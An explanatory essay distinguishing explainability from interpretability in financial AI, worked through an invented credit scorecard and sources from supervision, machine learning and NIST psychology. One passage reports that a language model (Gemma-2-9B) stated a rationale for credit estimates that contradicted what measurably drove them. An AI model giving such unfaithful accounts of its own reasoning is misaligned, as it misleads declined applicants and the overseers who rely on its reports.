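# Explainability and Interpretability as Separate Concepts in Financial AI

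## A declined loan and two questions about it

Banks, insurers, investors and their supervisors want artificial intelligence to be explainable and interpretable. Both properties concern whether people can make sense of a model, a procedure that turns data about a customer, company or market into an estimate that someone acts on. The estimate may be a borrower's chance of default or a share's return next month. Some writers use the two terms as synonyms, while others distinguish them, but not always in the same way. A small invented example with numbers shows how the two properties differ.

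Suppose a lender knows three things about each applicant: the debt-to-income ratio (the percentage of income that goes to debt payments), the number of missed payments on record, and the length of the credit history in years. A scorecard, which is a fixed formula for rating applicants, combines them into a score z:

z = −4 + 0.05 × debt-to-income + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years of credit history

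The score z is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A score of zero means that default and repayment are equally likely, and a negative score means that repayment is more likely. The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Our applicant has a ratio of 40, one missed payment and two years of history, so z = −4 + 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −1.4, and the probability of default is 19.8%. The lender declines anyone above 10%, or a z of about −2.2, so it declines this applicant, whose z is 0.8 above the cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) work through a step of almost the same size in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, where a rise in default probability from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds.

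Real scorecards have more inputs and usually sort each one into bands that carry points, but a clerk can still look up the points and add them by hand. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) treats this as the format's main attraction. Such formulas are built with logistic regression. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), it became the industry default by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending.

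### How the model works, and why it declined this applicant

One question about this refusal is how the model works, and the formula is a complete answer. One more missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 for any applicant. Eight more years of credit history offset this increase. Anyone with a calculator can predict every decision the lender will make, and can object that eight years is too much or too little.

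A different question is why the lender declined this applicant. It concerns one output, and the person asking is often the applicant. The formula seems to settle this too, since debt-to-income contributes 2.0 and is the largest positive term. But nearly everyone has some debt. A term counts as a reason for refusal only by comparison with what a successful applicant would have had in its place, and successful applicants differ:

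| | Declined applicant | Approved applicant A | Approved applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Years of history | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Score z | −1.4 | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Default probability | 19.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gap due to debt | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap due to missed payments | | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gap due to history | | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The missed payment is the main reason for the decline when the applicant is compared with A, but it explains nothing when the comparison is with B, who also missed one. Debt is then the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same shift in a simulation of credit bureau records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency accounted for the largest part of the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had only just passed. When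 the comparison was with passing applicants whose payment histories were closer to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use accounted for the largest part. Their model was far more complex than our three-term scorecard, which shows the same shift, so complexity is not the cause.

Another approach is to ask what change would have reversed the decision, without comparing the applicant to other people. Without the missed payment, z would have been −2.2 and the probability 9.98%, just inside the limit. A debt-to-income ratio of 24 or ten years of history would have had the same effect. All three answers are true, and the formula does not rank them. So even when anyone can read the model and see exactly how it reached the decision, someone still has to choose which answer to give when asked why the loan was declined.

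### Replacing the scorecard

The lender could replace the scorecard with boosted trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ratio is above 35 or whether there is a missed payment, in which every path ends in a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 end points each.

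An engineer can still trace an application through every one of those trees, and each step is simple. But a missed payment no longer has a single weight. Its effect depends on the other inputs, so it may matter a great deal in a two-year file and hardly at all in a fifteen-year one. That flexibility is the reason for using trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than people who repay. However, using trees makes both questions harder to answer. Nobody can hold the whole model in mind, and, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out, it is hard to gauge how much any one input contributed when each tree may use several. That contribution has to be estimated,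 whereas it can be read directly from a scorecard.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, with weights that can number in the millions or billions. If the lender gave it the same three inputs, its decision would be harder to follow only in degree. But lenders use networks largely because they can take in raw records. At the digital bank Nubank, the earlier model was a set of boosted trees working on 291 features, mostly quantities that a person had defined. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, joined those features to a network of 330 million parameters that processes each customer's transactions directly. They could then drop 90% of the hand-built transaction features that had become redundant, with no loss in performance. The system is now used in credit decisions for more than 100 million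 users.

Here the "why" question becomes harder to answer in words. The scorecard has a "missed payments" column because someone put it there. In a network trained on strings of transactions, a pattern spread over many numbers plays that column's role, and the pattern has no name. One example is PRAGMA, a family of networks from the financial company Revolut. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained these networks on 24 billion banking events and, in one set-up, placed a plain linear model on top. That last step has exactly the form of our scorecard, with inputs multiplied by weights and then summed. But the inputs are numbers that the network has computed, 192 of them in the smallest version, and none of them means anything like "years of credit history", so being able to read the formula does little to explain a decision.

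Finally, the lender might paste the application into a language model and ask for a probability of default. AlMarri and colleagues did this with three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Nobody had fitted these models to the loan records, so their information about credit came from general text. "How does it work?" therefore also covers where the model's associations between borrowers' traits and default came from, which the lender cannot learn from its own data. The estimate may also not be repeatable. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, notes that language models choose words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs.

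The "why" question changes in an odder way, because the model will now readily write an answer. In the LendingClub experiment, one of the three models, Gemma-2-9B, stated that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but a separate measurement of what moved its estimates indicated that high ratios pushed them toward repayment. These were small models from 2024, so their accuracy is little guide to that of current ones. But better prose does not obviously make a fluent reason easier to check. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluency makes an ungrounded credit rationale dangerous because it is persuasive.

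### Terms for models and for explanations

A model that people cannot follow is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that its owner keeps secret. Our scorecard would be a black box to the applicant if the lender refused to show the weights. Publishing them would fix that, but a model with ten thousand trees would still be too complicated to follow if the lender published it. A bank that rents a language model may face both obstacles, and renting is common. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. That figure covers all uses, not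 only lending.

How complex a model must be to count as opaque is a matter of opinion. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* counts XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, among the black boxes. AlMarri and colleagues use LightGBM, which builds much the same kind of model, as their "transparent and interpretable baseline". The labels differ because AlMarri and colleagues are comparing LightGBM with a language model, and almost any model looks transparent in that comparison.

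An inherently interpretable model is restricted to a form that people can read, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. Rudin holds that such a model supplies its own explanation, which is accurate because it is the model itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output (as in the lower rows of the table above), or a counterfactual explanation, such as the statement that a ratio of 24 would have meant approval. For the scorecard, both can be calculated directly from the formula. For boosted trees or a neural network, an analyst typically runs the model on many altered copies of the application and infers the explanation from the results, so the explanation may misrepresent the model.

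Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) write in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* that a person whose credit card application failed wants a local explanation, while regulators and developers want a global one. The scorecard provides both with one line of algebra. Boosted trees need a separate explanation for each, because knowing that a missed payment drove this refusal does not show how a missed payment would affect the next application.

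Both "how" and "why" questions can be global or local. A supervisor may ask the global question of why a model refuses so many young applicants, and an engineer may trace how a single application went through the decision trees, which is a local question.

### Why finance presses both questions

Lenders often have to justify refusals, and US law entitles declined applicants to specific reasons. Firms and their supervisors also have to check models before relying on them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned as early as 2001 that a black box gives no confidence in its ratings if the bank's own staff understand it poorly. They add that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand.

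In the third quarter of 2025, the credit model at Upstart, an American lending marketplace, became more conservative. Applications reached a three-year high, but the conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the finance chief said fee revenue was about 6% below the company's plan, mainly because of the model. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that new loans totaled $2.9 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and that the share price fell 14.8%. A cautious forecast also contributed to the fall.

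Management said the model had tightened in response to signs of economic stress. On the same call, the chief executive, Dave Girouard, described the system as "behaving exactly as it was designed" and later as "maybe overreacting". An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the account confusing. Investors learned why the model had tightened, but not how strongly it reacts to such signals or whether it would do so again next quarter.

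### Working definitions

The field has not settled which word goes with which question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that explainability has no commonly agreed definition. They link interpretability to "how" and explainability to "why". The US standards institute does the reverse, and Yeo and colleagues put both questions under interpretability.

From here on, interpretability means the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and explainability means the degree to which someone can give a person reasons for a model's output. Both depend on who the person is. For convenience, these definitions stay close to those of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which come from financial supervision, where the terms are often used. This choice leaves open whether other authors use the words wrongly, and even whether interpretability and explainability are two separate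 properties.

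## Understanding the model versus giving reasons for its output

The working definitions closely follow those in a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that assists supervisors. In that paper, interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings. It answers "how" questions, such as how a model determined that a property should not be insured. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain the model's output to a human. It answers "why" questions, such as why the model recommended accepting a credit application.

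Explainability and interpretability both come in degrees. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may only get the answer "yes, to a certain extent". How much is enough depends on the context and on what the assessor requires.

The same contrast appears outside supervision. In *What is AI interpretability?*, an IBM page that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, McGrath and Jonker distinguish understanding a model's inner workings from providing reasons for its outputs. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, describes external methods as the usual way to make non-interpretable models more explainable. In this usage, a lender's boosted-tree model that nobody can follow is not very interpretable, but it may be fairly explainable if a post-hoc method supplies reasons for each refusal.

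Pérez-Cruz and colleagues drew their definitions from a selection of academic papers. Most of those papers distinguish interpretability from explainability differently, and they also differ on whether interpretability is a property of a model, an explanation, or a model in relation to a particular person.

### Three earlier uses of the words

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use only the term "interpretability", which they define as the ability to explain a system to a person or present it in terms that the person understands. Because this definition already includes explaining, it leaves no separate property to call "explainability". They do distinguish global from local interpretability, but their example of the local kind is knowing why a particular loan application failed, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would call explainability.

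Doshi-Velez and Kim treat interpretability as a property of a system in relation to a human, and they want researchers to measure it by testing people. In one proposed experiment, people see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. In another, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Ideally, the result would depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether that is the model itself or a post-hoc account of it, so a scorecard would not rate higher simply because it is a scorecard.

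A year earlier, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. Lipton sorts them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model once it is trained. Transparency takes three forms:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
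- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a single solution.

This is close to the division between "how" and "why", with post-hoc interpretability renamed explainability. But Lipton's post-hoc category covers more than reasons for an output. It also includes pictures of what a network has learned, lists of similar past cases, and the way people explain their own decisions. A loan officer can justify a refusal even though nobody can trace what happened in the officer's brain, and Lipton points out that the process of deciding may be distinct from the process of explaining. Transparency is a property of a model or its training, although simulatability also depends on a person's ability to follow the model's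 calculations. Post-hoc interpretability is a property of a model combined with a method of extracting information from it.

Rudin distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable" machine learning by how people build the models. An interpretable model has a constrained form, which makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what people know about the domain. A lender might require, for example, that estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise. Rudin treats interpretability as a property of a model relative to a domain, and denies that a single definition could serve every domain. Explainable machine learning means building a second model to account for a black box. The second model is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour, so an explanation in this sense is a relation between two models and doesn't require giving anyone a reason.

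This vocabulary suits Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than explanations of black boxes. It also defines "explanation" much more narrowly than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do. For them, a lender that reads the main reason for a refusal off a short scorecard has explained the output without building or needing a second model. Rudin considers the word "explanation" misleading for second models, since one may match the black box's predictions while relying on different inputs. She thinks "summaries of predictions" or "trends" would be more accurate.

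### Lipton's tests on a short and a long scorecard

The three-input scorecard that declined our applicant passes all of Lipton's tests for transparency. A person can simulate it, because calculating the score takes only three multiplications and three additions. Every input and weight has a plain meaning. For example, one more missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose logistic regression for its credit models partly because it is interpretable, and used similarly plain inputs, such as the number of late payments and the average age of accounts.

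The training procedure is transparent too. Training a logistic regression means finding the weights that minimise a bowl-shaped measure of error, so any competent training run on the same data ends at the same weights, as long as no input duplicates the others and no combination of inputs perfectly separates defaulters from repayers.

Suppose the scorecard keeps its form but has 300 inputs. That is realistic, since Nubank's earlier credit model took 291, although it was made of boosted trees. At ten seconds a term, a clerk would need 50 minutes to score one applicant by hand, which may still be reasonable. But the long scorecard fails the strict form of the simulatability test, because the clerk could not contemplate all 300 terms at once. Rudin puts the limit of human attention at seven items, give or take two, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a figure of about seven rules.

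Decomposability weakens in a less obvious way. Suppose the long scorecard includes the number of missed payments, with a weight of 1.1, and the number of accounts with at least one missed payment, with a weight of −0.3. An applicant with one missed payment has one such account, so the two terms add up to 0.8, as before. Among borrowers who have missed the same number of payments, the −0.3 lowers the scores of those who missed them on more accounts. Three missed payments on one account add 3.0 to the score, while one on each of three accounts adds 2.4. This pattern is sensible, since repeated misses on one account suggest a borrower who has stopped paying, but a reader has to look at both terms to see it. Anyone who read the −0.3 by itself would conclude that falling behind on an account makes a borrower safer. With 300 inputs there are 44,850 pairs of terms. In Lipton's medical example of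 the same problem, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

The model remains algorithmically transparent because its bowl-shaped loss surface has more dimensions but still has a single lowest point, under the same conditions as before. When many inputs overlap, however, the weights can be hard to interpret even though they are unique, because the surface is nearly flat in some directions around that point and a slightly different sample of borrowers could produce quite different weights.

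Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, list decision trees as inherently interpretable, along with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They set no limit on size, although their figure of seven rules seems to exclude a tree with dozens of branches. This matters for a bank because saying "we use logistic regression" identifies the type of model but doesn't establish whether anyone at the bank understands it.

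### Which property implies the other

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold that inherently interpretable models are explainable, but that explainable models are not necessarily interpretable. Their paper therefore concentrates on models that are not interpretable, reasoning that interpretable ones should also be explainable and so give regulators less trouble.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, appear to contradict them. They write in *Explaining Explanations* that "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the paper in a footnote for the remark that the two concepts are interlinked, just before stating the opposite implication, that interpretable models are explainable. The same footnote reports that Thampi's 2022 textbook makes interpretability a building block of explainability, which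 also runs opposite to their implication. A chapter of that book, Manning's *Path to explainable AI*, has a demanding definition of interpretability, which includes consistently estimating what a model will predict and understanding when it has made a mistake.

The contradiction comes from the definitions. Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. It is interpretable if it describes a system's internals in a way people can understand, which requires simple descriptions and vocabulary that is meaningful to the user. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. For explainability, they consider interpretability alone insufficient and want an account that is also complete and can withstand questions and audits.

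Three ways of accounting for a refused loan show what this does to the labels:

| | A person can follow the model | A person can understand the account | The account predicts other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input scorecard, with its formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boosted trees, with a one-line reason | No | Yes | No |
| Boosted trees, with every tree printed out | No | No | Yes |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretable" for the first column and "explainable" for something close to the second. Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretable" for the second column and require both the second and the third for "explainable". The boosted trees with a one-line reason are therefore explainable but not interpretable in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' terms, and interpretable but not explainable in Gilpin and colleagues' terms. In each usage, one property implies the other, and this example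 shows that the converse is false. The two groups may still agree about everything a lender could observe.

This reading is tidier than what Gilpin and colleagues wrote. They never give a formal definition that joins the two scales, and they move between interpretable explanations and interpretable models. They also treat completeness as a matter of degree. A perfectly complete account of a neural network would list all its operations and parameters, and nobody could read it, so they recommend letting people trade simplicity for detail. "Explainable" therefore cannot require perfect completeness, but they don't specify how much it does require. Still, if explainability means interpretability plus something else, it implies interpretability by definition, and their sentence follows.

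Other sources also treat explainability as requiring interpretability, but for different reasons. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "explainability" to mean connecting a model to existing scientific knowledge. It argues that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because a scientist has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to physics. Packt's textbook for practitioners, *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, defines explainability as everything in interpretability plus human-friendly explanations of the model's inner workings and training. A later Packt edition warns that many academics reverse its definitions.

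Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for generating explanations, describes a group of authors who treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability and argue that transparent models can explain their outputs by default. These are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. The first means that no model is explainable without being interpretable. The second means that interpretability is enough to make a model explainable, but something else might also be enough.

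Neither implication is reliable under the working definitions used here. Suppose a data vendor supplies our scorecard's three inputs under the names A, B and C and won't disclose what they measure. The lender's staff can still calculate every score, predict every decision and see exactly how each input changes the result. By the test of simulatability, the model is as interpretable as before. But the only reason they can give a declined applicant is that B was too high, which barely counts as a reason. The model fails Lipton's decomposability test, which requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful. The Institute's implication holds only if interpretability includes this requirement, and the phrase "inner workings" leaves that unclear. A supervisor who assumes that every scorecard is explainable could overlook a lender that can't give applicants meaningful reasons.

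People can also give a reason for a model's output without understanding the model. With boosted trees, an analyst can delete the missed payment from an application, run the model again and find that the refusal becomes an approval. This gives the applicant a true and useful reason, though nobody has understood the trees. Gambhir and colleagues would probably reply that the analyst has interpreted the model a little, since they count probing a model's responses as a way to gain some interpretability. That is fair, but it considerably weakens the claim that interpretability is a prerequisite for explanation. If one rerun counts as interpretation, almost any model that people can run is partly interpretable, and the prerequisite excludes very little beyond reasons made up without examining the model.

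### Whether "how" and "why" come apart

The definitions in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues rely on a contrast between "how" and "why", which ordinary English doesn't keep separate. One of their interpretability questions is "How did this model determine that the property should not be insured?", but a natural answer would be a reason, such as "it is on a flood plain". Changing "how did" to "why did" would hardly alter the request.

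"Why" questions also lead back to the model's workings. Our applicant asks why the lender refused, and the lender answers that the missed payment was decisive. When the applicant asks why it mattered so much, the lender explains that the scorecard adds 0.8 for each missed payment. When the applicant asks why the weight is 0.8, the lender explains that this weight, in combination with the others, best fitted its past borrowers. The first answer gives a reason, the second gives part of the formula, and the third gives a fact about training. For a neural network, Gilpin and colleagues treat "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" as a question about how the network processes the input. They compare the answer to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of each step that the program took. A literal answer is useless for a large network, because there are too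 many steps to follow. The image classifier they use as an example performs about ten billion operations for a single picture.

Gilpin and colleagues also mention "why-should" questions, which ask for a justification rather than a cause. Suppose a typing error turns our applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 40 into 400. The score rises from −1.4 to 16.6, and the lender refuses the application. Since the correct score would also have led to a refusal, the lender can honestly defend the decision by pointing to the missed payment and the short credit history. The lender has then justified the refusal without explaining the score, almost all of which came from the error. Someone would have to look at the calculation to find that cause.

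Asking why a model produced an output can mean asking for a justification or for a cause. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that explaining a complex model requires reasoning and justification for its decisions. A justification is clearly distinct from an account of how the model reached its output, but a good one may have little to do with the model. A causal explanation has to include at least part of that account. McGrath and Jonker separate interpretability from explainability, but on the same page they list types of interpretability, one of which concerns how a model reached its output and another why it did.

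A causal reason still gives a person much less than an understanding of the model, because it may not let them predict the model's output in new cases. The prediction experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose would detect this difference. Suppose our applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment. A friend has no missed payments, two years of credit history and a debt-to-income ratio of 60. The applicant can't tell from the reason whether the lender will approve the friend, and might even guess that it will. Anyone with the formula can calculate the friend's score of −1.2 and default probability of 23.1%, and so predict another refusal.

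On this view, having a reason and understanding the model differ in degree, according to how much of the model's behaviour a person can work out. Reasons for several refusals might eventually let the applicant predict the friend's result. Lipton similarly notes that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of a model's parameters.

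The overlap creates a practical difficulty for banks, because supervisors often write "explainability" when they want to know how a model produces its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US agencies that define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". They also report that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority ties it to understanding a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both would count as interpretability under the paper's own definitions. The paper itself also uses "explainability" this way when it describes an overarching requirement that a model be explainable with regard to how it arrived at an outcome. It adds that deep neural networks may struggle to meet this requirement if supervisors read it strictly. A bank that responded with a list of reasons for individual refusals would satisfy the Institute's definition of explainability but could still fail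 the requirement.

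## The opposite definitions from the US standards institute

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for an account of how a system reached its output, which is what the supervisors quoted above want from banks. NIST uses "interpretability" for what an output means to the person who has to act on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are the opposite of theirs.

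*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8367; Broniatowski, 2021), a review of experimental psychology, defines an explanation as a description of the process that produced an output. Explanations are usually detailed and technical, and people often want them so that they can improve the algorithm. An interpretation puts the output in context by relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences.

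NIST carried the distinction into *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary guide to managing AI risk, published in January 2023. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it made a decision. Interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's "designed functional purposes", or "why" it made the decision.

These definitions have outlasted a change in the government's name for the technology. In 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that the agency was revising version 1.0, but it still offered that version for download. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, notes in a framework for its examiners that federal agencies began to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" after an executive order that year. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated in September 2026,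 still lists the framework under its old title.

### A warning light, a tenancy and a loan

Broniatowski's shortest example is a car's check-engine light. An explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic. Most drivers need only the interpretation, although it contains no information about what is wrong. The mechanic needs the explanation, and usually gets it as a diagnostic code that takes training to read.

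In a longer example, an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. The explanation is that the algorithm is a logistic regression with certain coefficients, and anyone who puts the applicant's details into the equation gets a probability of success below the threshold. The explanation need not single out any fact about the applicant, though an analyst might notice that rental history contributes most. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky for lack of a rental history. Understanding this takes no knowledge of machine learning, only some idea of why landlords care about rental histories. The interpretation also suggests a remedy, which is to build up a rental history.

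For our declined loan applicant, a NIST explanation would be the scorecard's arithmetic, which starts at −4, adds the three terms and gives a 19.8% probability of default, above the lender's 10% limit. A fuller explanation would also describe how the lender fitted the weights to data on its past borrowers.

In NIST's sense, an interpretation depends on who is reading. For a loan officer, the output means that about one in five applicants like this one would default, roughly twice the risk that the lender accepts, so the officer should decline. The applicant might instead be told, "Your credit record is short and already includes a missed payment, so we can't be confident that you would keep up with this loan. If you cut your debt payments from 40% to 24% of your income, we would expect to approve it." On an income of $4,000 a month, that means cutting debt payments from $1,600 to $960.

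### Fuzzy-trace theory

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people represent a piece of information in several ways at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact detail, such as "a 19.8% probability of default", and a gist keeps the essential meaning, such as "too risky". Gists vary in precision. A categorical gist sorts things into kinds, the most basic being "some" and "none", while a more precise ordinal gist ranks them as more or less.

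The theory's main claim about decisions is that people prefer the least precise representation that still separates their options. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with approved applicant A, whose default probability was 4.7%. The categories "too risky" and "acceptable" are enough to decide between them. If the lender instead has money for only one more loan and must choose between A and approved applicant B, at 5.7%, both are acceptable, so the lender needs the comparison "B is riskier." But if B would pay 10% interest and A only 8%, A is better on risk and B on income, so the lender has to calculate. If a default costs half the loan and all the interest, $100 lent for a year earns a little over $5 on average from A and more than $6.50 from B.

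The classic evidence on gist comes from choices between gambles. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

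The two descriptions are numerically equivalent, so people in both groups would choose the same way if they relied only on the numbers. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the preference reverses because people rely on the gist of the options. People in the first group prefer certainty because they compare saving some people with saving either some or none. Those in the second group prefer the gamble because they compare some people dying with either some or none dying.

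Reyna and Brainerd tested this account in 1991 by deleting parts of the gambles. When they removed the zero outcome, in which the programme saved nobody or nobody died, both options had the same gist and the effect disappeared. When they kept it and removed the other outcome, the effect grew. Prospect theory, the leading rival account, assigns the zero outcome no value, so deleting it should have made no difference. Deleting words may also have made the gambles vaguer, which could explain part of the result.

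For designers of explanations, the most important part of the theory is that people form gists alongside verbatim representations, not from them. If that is right, a more precise explanation may not improve anyone's interpretation. An applicant can follow every step from −4 to 19.8% and still not know whether 19.8% is high. Broniatowski similarly argues that charts need base rates, thresholds and other signs of which differences are meaningful.

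Experts rely on gists more than novices do, so a gist is not just a simplified version for beginners. Broniatowski imagines a computer scientist comparing programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice might prefer the program with the higher score. The expert sees that 52.4% is hardly better than chance, and that reversing every answer from the other program would make it right 73.3% of the time.

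The gambling experiments are only indirect evidence for NIST's definitions, because their participants didn't have to make sense of a model. Broniatowski cites preliminary data for the claim that interpreting an output and explaining it are separate processes. The report also mentions an experiment in which a transparent model with few inputs did not help people predict more accurately, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes because it gave them too much to take in. This suggests that seeing how a model works doesn't guarantee a good decision, but that could be true even if the mind had no separate gist representations. Four years later, in the slides *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues described the lack of psychometric evaluations of the two properties as a gap and presented a study meant to fill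 it.

### The two vocabularies side by side

For the refused loan, the table compares NIST's vocabulary with the more common usage, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues broadly share with Atf and Lewis.

| | Example | Common usage | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The formula and the steps from −4 to 19.8% | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Reasons for one output | The missed payment tipped the decision | Explainability | Unclear |
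| Meaning for the user | Too risky for now; reduce your debts and reapply | No separate name | Interpretability |

NIST's definitions differ by more than an exchange of the labels "explainability" and "interpretability", along with "how" and "why", so a bank cannot translate one vocabulary into the other just by swapping the two words.

The swap fails because "why" means something different in each. Broniatowski describes a loan-recommendation system as a stack of levels, with computers and data storage at the bottom, followed by the computation, the neural network, the determination of a credit score and, at the top, the loan recommendation. A "how" question moves down the stack and a "why" question moves up. For example, the system runs the network to determine a credit score, and it determines the score to recommend whether to lend. These answers to "why" state purposes, whereas Pérez-Cruz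 and colleagues use the word to ask for the reasons behind an output.

Reasons and meaning can each occur without the other. "Take the car to a mechanic" tells the driver what the warning light means without explaining why it came on. "Debt-to-income contributed 2.0 to your score" gives a reason, but it means little to most applicants. A bank that swapped the two terms would read NIST's interpretability as requiring reasons. It could then send the applicant the debt-to-income sentence, which does not meet NIST's definition of interpretability.

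NIST has thus named something that has no common name. Lipton's decomposability is close, since it requires a model's inputs and weights to have an intuitive meaning. But even if every part of our scorecard is meaningful, an applicant who sees its output, a probability of 19.8%, may still have no idea what to do next.

This also changes which models count as interpretable. Rudin would call our short scorecard interpretable because of its restricted form. For Broniatowski, a simple form isn't enough, because linear models and decision trees make sense to people with some data science training, and may not give even them the context they need to apply their own goals. Broniatowski suggests a system that helps ordinary users make meaningful decisions may even be less explainable to them.

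The two vocabularies also lead to different views of who needs explainability and who needs interpretability. According to FinRegLab, a finance research body, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* holds that explainability is more useful to developers and data scientists, while interpretability is important to users and regulators. The claim about regulators fits banking poorly, because a supervisor can't use the message "too risky for now" to judge whether a credit model is sound.

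### Where a borrower's "why" belongs

When our applicant asks why the lender refused, a natural answer is "because you missed a payment". NIST's documents differ on whether such an answer falls under explainability or interpretability.

In the rental example, Broniatowski classes a statement of this kind as a causal explanation: the landlord rejected the application because the applicant has no rental history, and people without one are riskier. But the lack of a rental history is also the content of the interpretation. Elsewhere in the report, Broniatowski writes that credit applicants need to know why a system generated its result, and treats this as a matter of interpretability. In the 2023 framework, NIST likewise recommends addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction.

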